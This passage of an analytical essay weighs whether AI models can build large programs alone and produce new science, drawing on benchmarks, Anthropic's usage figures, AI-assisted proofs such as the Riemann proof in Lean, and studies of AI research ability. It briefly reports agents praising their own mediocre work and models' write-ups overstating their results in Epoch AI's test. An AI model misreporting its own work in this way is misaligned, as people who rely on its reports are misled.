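Brooks's division of the work gives one possible explanation. If coding originally took up about 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by about 30%, since 1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) is about 1.3. This is a rough illustration, because the 180% is the top of a range and more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding. Some of the extra code may also have gone into improvements that developers would otherwise have skipped, making releases better but not more frequent. In that case downloads would presumably have risen, and on the whole they didn't.

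### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing an autonomous run. Agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

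This index is probably better evidence of general capability than any of the coding benchmarks, even though it contains no huge software project. Its projects cover many kinds of work, including design and video, and most have no test suite that an agent could run until everything passes. A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is therefore hard to explain by easy verification alone. But most projects still fall below a professional's standard, and the score comes from the company that makes the model. The index also covers only the finished work a client would receive, not whether the client could build on it a year later.

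### Anthropic's own code and research

Anthropic has published two figures about its own use of Claude that are easy to confuse. The first is the share of its code contributions that Claude wrote, which the company reported in a securities filing summarised in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The second is the share of its AI research and development work that Claude led. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February.

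The first figure measures who wrote the code, so a change counts as Claude's even if an engineer explained it in detail and rejected two versions before approving the third. Anthropic also reported that its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line, and that each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results apply here, useful output grew by far less.

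The second figure is about who was in charge of the work, which is much closer to what a test without supervision is meant to measure. But people supervised this work too, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Agents have praised their own mediocre work before, as the engineer who built the video-game scaffold found. The figure's increase is harder to dismiss than its level, since a rater that was too generous in August was presumably too generous in February as well.

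The gap between 90% and 26% fits the view that models took over writing code before they took over deciding what to write. But the gap doesn't measure the size of that difference, because one figure is based on a count of code and the other on a rating of research.

### Upkeep without people

There seems to be no well-documented case of agents building a large system alone and then keeping it running for months for people who depended on it. New features were already breaking old ones during the two weeks of work on Carlini's compiler, and work on a benchmark program ends once the grader has run. Rašić's browser comes closest. Claude has repaired and extended its own code for about two months, and Rašić has never read that code. But Rašić still chooses what to work on next, and he can switch to another browser if an update breaks this one.

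METR raised the possibility in 2025 that poor code might matter less if people never had to read it, but thought this somewhat unlikely because good tests and documentation seem useful to anyone working on a growing project. SlopCodeBench provides some support for METR's doubt. Between the first round and the last, the average cost per round more than doubled, and the rate at which agents passed the main tests fell from 65% to 36%. However, the later requirements may simply have been harder.

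Agents may also make it sensible to replace some programs rather than maintain them. If the bakery's payroll program became too tangled to update, an agent could write a new one for a few dollars, and the owner might never need tidy code. But the new program would reproduce only what the specification and tests covered. After a year of small repairs, the old one would probably also handle cases that nobody had written down, such as an employee leaving mid-month while off sick.

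## The claim that models cannot produce new science, compared with the software test

An agent can finish a very large program without discovering anything, so some sceptics ask instead whether language models can produce new knowledge. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said in April 2025 that models had memorised almost every known fact but hadn't, as far as he knew, made "a single new discovery".

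### Wyeth's claim and Demski's question

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AI agents, made the same complaint in more detail. He thought models could use standard methods to solve problems they had never seen, but couldn't do novel research. He wrote that they had proved no theorem anyone cares about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Abram Demski, another theorist, quoted this and asked readers for counterexamples.

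Demski had heard a rumour of a model producing a new scientific idea. A chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work had reportedly asked a model, which explained what was probably going wrong and proposed a change that fixed it. The chemist then searched for the idea online and couldn't find it. Demski thought a model might well have learned facts that no document states. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various named ones, and it could then identify the city as Paris. But the researchers already knew the answer, so the experiment couldn't show that a model had discovered something new to people.

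Readers offered several candidates, and other readers found something wrong with most of them. Google's AI co-scientist gave a team of biologists five hypotheses, one of which matched a result they hadn't yet published. But they had published a related finding and had given it to the system. DeepMind's FunSearch used a model to write millions of programs, a few of which solved a known geometry problem better than anyone had before. One reader objected that the model was only a component of a larger system, and that nothing more seemed to have come of FunSearch once the engineers moved on.

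Wyeth replied that proving any open conjecture in mathematics would count, provided nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. He described his standard as "conceptual knowledge production", which is vaguer and probably harder to meet.

The debate also produced a stricter version of the claim, under which a single insight is not enough because it may be luck. A model must, by itself, generate real insights and recognise them at least as often as human scientists do.

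Recognising a model's correct ideas can be harder than generating them. Suppose one in a hundred of the model's ideas is right, and a judge accepts every right idea and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of a hundred ideas, the judge will accept about six, only one of which is right. If the judge never accepts a wrong idea, only the right one gets through, and the model can be useful even if it is wrong 99 times out of 100. Ideas can be judged that reliably in mathematics, but not in most of science.

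### Conjectures and algorithms

The original claim was false by March 2026 under Wyeth's rule about open conjectures. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on a problem for several weeks when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. Willison (2026) quotes Knuth as saying that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

In May an internal OpenAI model answered a much more famous question. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than *n* and eventually falls below *n*^(1+δ) for any fixed δ > 0. According to the announcement quoted in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, the model's proof constructs arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many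 values of *n*. The proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that 0.014 works. For a million points, the extra factor, *n*^0.014, is only about 1.2, but Erdős's conjecture was about what happens as *n* grows without limit.

People contributed the question, Sawin's refinement and the checking. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) says nine outside mathematicians did the checking. A postdoctoral researcher who read the proof thought it was inspired by results in the literature but changed them substantially. That puts the proof somewhere between Wyeth's two categories, where most human proofs would also fall.

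By July, a counterexample had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A single map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute it. METR credits the counterexample, which works in three or more dimensions, to Claude Fable and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. This suggests that a task can require an idea even when its answer is about as easy to verify as possible.

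October's results on algorithms are closer to software. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the best known methods took roughly *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the best known methods took roughly *n*³. Computer scientists had assumed that nobody could reduce either exponent, and had used those assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard. An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that both assumptions are false. The computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). They could hardly have done that without understanding it. The exponents fall to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

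Even for a billion numbers, the first improvement would save less than 2% of the steps, before counting any overhead the new method adds. A software benchmark that measured speed would give the model almost no credit for this important discovery.

How often models succeed at such problems is less clear. In August OpenAI published ten results on problems where, it said, nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. Each cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had tried a thousand, each of the ten results would have cost $200,000, which would still be cheap, but the model would have failed 99% of the time. In October the company released 377 more results. Most came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann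 Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If it is true, a standard formula for the number of primes up to *x* is never off by much more than the square root of *x*. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

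Before the proof, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and had left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude didn't prove it, but as a by-product it found new results about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work, and that another employee worked with Claude to put it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Before that checking, people had contributed little more than the name of a famous problem.

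The successful attempt involved an expert throughout. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis and had tried to learn every tool that might be useful. He says he and Claude had a toy version of the problem that combined two ideas, one of them already new and surprising. He guided the work to the real situation that resembled the toy one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

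He gives one example of what Claude did. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, due to Stepanov, builds a function that vanishes several times at each point being counted. A function of limited complexity can vanish only so many times, which limits the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times. Alpöge and Claude looked for one in a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that for a sum of length *X* the chain should have √*X* links, or a million links for a sum of length a trillion. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He says there were tens of such moments.

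*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the dates from Alpöge's timeline. The timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant" and ends 41 days later with a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

Marcus, who made the bets on AI-written software, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had found it alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he argues that current AI couldn't have done so. He is right that this wasn't an autonomous run, but it is harder to say whether it could have been. Sumner's failed attempt is some evidence for Marcus, although it also shows that Claude could find new mathematics in the same area with almost no guidance. The division of credit rests on Alpöge's own account, and he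 works for the company that makes the model.

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, on why this success means more than the earlier ones. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch more often than any other. That weakens the doubt, which one can raise after any famous conjecture is solved, that the problem happened to suit AI. It also makes the hypothesis a threshold test like Marcus's, with much less room to choose the target afterwards. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution around 2035.

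### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper, since written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. That is 170 times as many lines as Carlini's compiler. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks it is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Unlike the compiler, it either works or it doesn't. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof just eight days earlier, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of them:

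1. **Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis?** The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. **Does it prove that statement, rather than one that only looks like it?** Two independent tools compared the two and found them identical.
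4. **Could the proof exploit a bug in the checker?** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, all accepted it. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false one.

No software project in the earlier sections had a specification or a verifier nearly as good as this proof had. Carlini's compiler could pass 99% of its tests and still fail on the next program, but Lean checks everything that a proof relies on. Marcus's software test requires bug-free code, and Alpöge and Claude produced 17 million lines of it, in the sense that matters for a proof. But the test also requires a specification in ordinary language. The proof also builds on Mathlib, which has over two million lines and took hundreds of people years to write.

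But the line count has little to do with the discovery. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked both versions and found that their theorems are identical. Some of the reduction comes from very dense code, but even an edition meant for people to read has only about 300,000 lines, less than a fiftieth of the original.

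In an earlier project, according to SiliconANGLE, an internal Anthropic model translated Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, a job that mathematicians had expected to take several years. The translation is comparable to the Riemann proof as a feat of programming, but it added almost nothing to science because Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s. The Jacobian counterexample, by contrast, was a real discovery that anyone could check in moments.

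### A proof that nobody has read

Marcus also wrote that the Riemann proof had so far introduced no new techniques or concepts. That was probably too strong even at the time, because Alpöge had described new ideas from Fourier analysis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities also mention new ideas in the proof. But he was right that nobody had drawn general lessons from it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

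Rubinstein is trying to change that with a guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen smaller statements but proves none of them outright. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this proof last.

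Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding is the purpose of mathematics, and that answers without it are worth much less than outsiders suppose. He doesn't think one can ask mathematicians for answers and skip the explanations, because people without that understanding don't know what to ask. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the future work that badly organised code will cause. The comparison fits quite well, since a correct proof that nobody can follow is like a program that passes its tests but nobody can extend. Mathematics has one advantage over software, because a theorem stays true while the bakery's tax rules will change. Mathematicians can therefore take years to tidy the proof without anything breaking.

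When there is also a written proof, a computer check covers less than people may assume. In September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe moving fluids. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* the dispute that followed over how much credit people and machines deserved. According to Torres, the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen then showed that OpenAI's Lean proof didn't correspond to its written one. The Lean proof could therefore be correct without any computer having checked the written argument.

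### Inventing a training method

AI research has no checker as good as Lean. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which takes time and money, and the result may depend on settings unrelated to the method.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a direct test of invention. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. So the models failed both to generate a good idea and to recognise one, as the stricter version of the science claim predicts.

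Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and the human method was already in their training data. A task can't test whether a model can invent a method once the model has been trained on it, a contamination problem that open conjectures don't have.

The standard was also severe, because Epoch AI picked a successful method from all the ideas that researchers had recently tried. Most human researchers with the same budget would presumably not have come up with anything as good. A fairer comparison would give the same task to a few people who hadn't heard of the method.

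In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers hadn't been published. The agents did all the engineering, and the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but code reviewers found a similar pattern, in which agents handled the implementation better than the choices that no test could check.

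*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides evidence against the claim. In each of its eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designs experiments and draws conclusions while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments, which separates judgement from engineering. Compared with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. The best model's efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the best model then was probably only about a quarter as efficient as the best expert.

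The findings are compatible because Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that failed Epoch AI's test, and because the tasks differ. Someone can be very good at choosing the next experiment within a line of research without being able to start a new one. Greenblatt's agents had also been bad at finding ideas, but TasteVal suggests that choosing experiments, at least, is no longer a weakness. Repeating Epoch AI's test with a method too new for Opus 5.5 to have seen should show whether the same is true of choosing ideas.

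### How fast discovery is growing

A striking result can be a rare one, so METR looked for changes in the overall rate of discovery. It counted any advance in public knowledge, including a security flaw or a faster algorithm, and compared 2026 with earlier years. Agents collected the data, and METR warns that it probably still contains mistakes.

The sharpest change was in security flaws. People reported 9 flaws in the widely used program cURL in all of 2025, and 36 in 2026 by late June. The count for the encryption library OpenSSL rose from 6 to 39 by early August. The number of flaws that attackers have used rose much less. One database recorded 10% more such flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of known flaws rose 45%. Attacks may lag behind discoveries, but many of the new flaws may also matter little.

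METR found that AI has probably sped up mathematics, but the effect is hard to measure. New combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though a paper isn't necessarily a discovery. Lists of problems written before 2026 are better evidence, because nobody could have chosen the problems to suit AI. AI helped solve three problems across five such lists during the year. METR wrote this before the autumn's results, so its assessment surely understates the speed-up.

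Surprisingly, METR found no clear speed-up in any of the seven long-running optimisation efforts it examined, which included the chess program Stockfish and a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. For Stockfish, a third party plays each new version 20,000 times against a fixed opponent, so the verifier is excellent. Yet contributors credited a language model for only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

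So a good verifier isn't enough. METR suggests several other explanations, including that people spend far more on looking for security flaws and that AI companies keep their best optimisations secret. These contests may also be too mature. Skilled people have already tried most of the easy improvements to Stockfish, whereas most of the world's software has never been carefully searched for flaws. Progress in mathematics wasn't slow, even though generations of mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, because the techniques were scattered across many specialities and a model's training covers all of them. According to Torres's summary of his comments, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

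### Laboratory science

Clear cases are much harder to find in laboratory science. The closest from early 2026 is in theoretical physics. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and physicists from several universities on gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Physicists had long assumed that, in the simplest approximation, the formula for a certain kind of gluon collision gives zero. GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula for a special case where the result is not zero, and an internal model proved it. The models contributed an idea as well as a proof, but the proof is mathematical, so nobody had to run an experiment to check it.

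For biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, the best evidence is about untested ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models generate hypotheses from puzzles in recent papers. They then asked the papers' authors how novel, feasible and likely to be true each hypothesis was, and whether they would pursue it. The 6,749 scientists who took part were a small minority of those invited, so they may not be typical.

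Reasoning models' hypotheses were as diverse as the scientists' own, which counts against the idea that models only repeat the most obvious suggestion. But every model was far less likely than people to propose that an expected effect doesn't exist. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis, however highly they rated it. Models also judged hypotheses poorly, giving nearly all of them fairly good scores and strongly favouring AI-written ones for novelty. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings judged up to 27% better than leading models, so some of this weakness may be easy to fix.

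None of this shows whether the hypotheses were true. A biologist may need months of laboratory time to test each one. If only one in a hundred is right, the laboratory will run out of money after testing far fewer hypotheses than the number of proofs a computer could check. A model could therefore be just as inventive in biology as in mathematics and still produce far fewer discoveries there.

### The two tests side by side

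| | Building a large program alone | Producing new science |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A test suite or an existing program, which can miss faults | In mathematics, a proof checker. Elsewhere, slow experiments and other scientists' opinions |
| Ideation | Little, if similar programs exist | Essential |
| Choice of question | Whoever writes the specification | Usually people, sometimes decades earlier |
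| Length | Weeks to years of human work | From one formula to 17 million lines |
| Reliability needed | Most parts have to work, every time someone uses them | One success in many attempts is enough |
| Contamination | Serious, since the model may have seen the program or one like it | Slight for an open problem, though the methods may be familiar |

The difference in reliability explains some seemingly strange results. Claude Fable found the Jacobian counterexample by July, but in the same month Fable 5 failed to produce working code for more than half of the tasks in Senior SWE-Bench. Mathematicians needed only one correct counterexample, however many wrong ones came first, while the benchmark allowed one attempt per task.

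Passing the software test therefore doesn't reliably predict passing the science test. By June, Opus 4.7 had rebuilt programs that would take an engineer weeks, yet the stronger Fable 5 achieved only 2% of the gain in Epoch AI's test. The Fermat project is a larger example. Passing the science test doesn't reliably predict passing the software test either, since a model can refute a famous conjecture without being able to maintain a payroll program.

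The two abilities are related, though. Newer models tend to do better at both, partly because companies train them on problems in both fields that a computer can score. If a model proves an important theorem, that is some evidence that it can program well, but it isn't conclusive. The Riemann proof required both abilities at once, and at the start a person guided the part that needed the most original thinking.

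Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree about almost everything else here, but both expect methods like these to work best where someone can check the answer. Marcus concludes that the proof won't help much in business or biology. He compares it to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and had few other uses. Yudkowsky points out that AI research is largely testable, so an AI that is very good at anything testable could become good at improving AI. The evidence so far suggests that "testable" is too broad a category. Models have made little progress on Epoch AI's training methods or Stockfish's improvements, though both are testable. Lean can check each small step of a proof separately, but someone has to run a whole training method to find out how well it works.

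### What is left of the claim

Wyeth's original statement that models had produced no insight is now false. The idea that they use only standard methods also looks doubtful. One could still describe the unit distance and Riemann proofs as new combinations of known techniques, but one could say the same of much of the best human mathematics.

His phrase "conceptual knowledge production" is harder to apply. Mathematicians value a new concept when other people use it on other problems, and that takes time. In a lecture McBurnett quotes, Tao distinguishes a theorem's "first proof" from its "right proof", which shows why the theorem is true. The Riemann hypothesis has only its first proof so far. If number theorists are using chains of theta lifts on other problems in 2028, the proof will have contributed a concept that is partly Claude's.

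Whether the stricter version holds depends on the field. In mathematics, models can now generate results faster than people can read them, and Lean can check which proofs are correct. Models are also becoming useful for criticising arguments that aren't in Lean. When a 940-page human-written draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's, readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours. In AI research, the failures in Epoch AI's test and in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the stricter claim still held for the models tested, although TasteVal makes it doubtful that the claim will hold for long. In laboratory science, there is no good evidence that models generate and recognise insights at a human rate without people.

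Choosing the question is the part of research that people have handed over to models least. Erdős, Riemann and the others had already identified problems worth solving, and there is no quick way to check that kind of judgement. The gluon formula and Claude's by-product results on the zeta function are exceptions, though people had chosen the area in both cases. This may also matter for the Nobel-calibre item in Marcus's bet with Brundage, which allows little or no human involvement. A panel could accept the Riemann proof as a discovery of that calibre and still reject it because Alpöge was involved. A clearer test would be to give a model a field and a budget but no problem, then count how many specialists were building on its results two years later.
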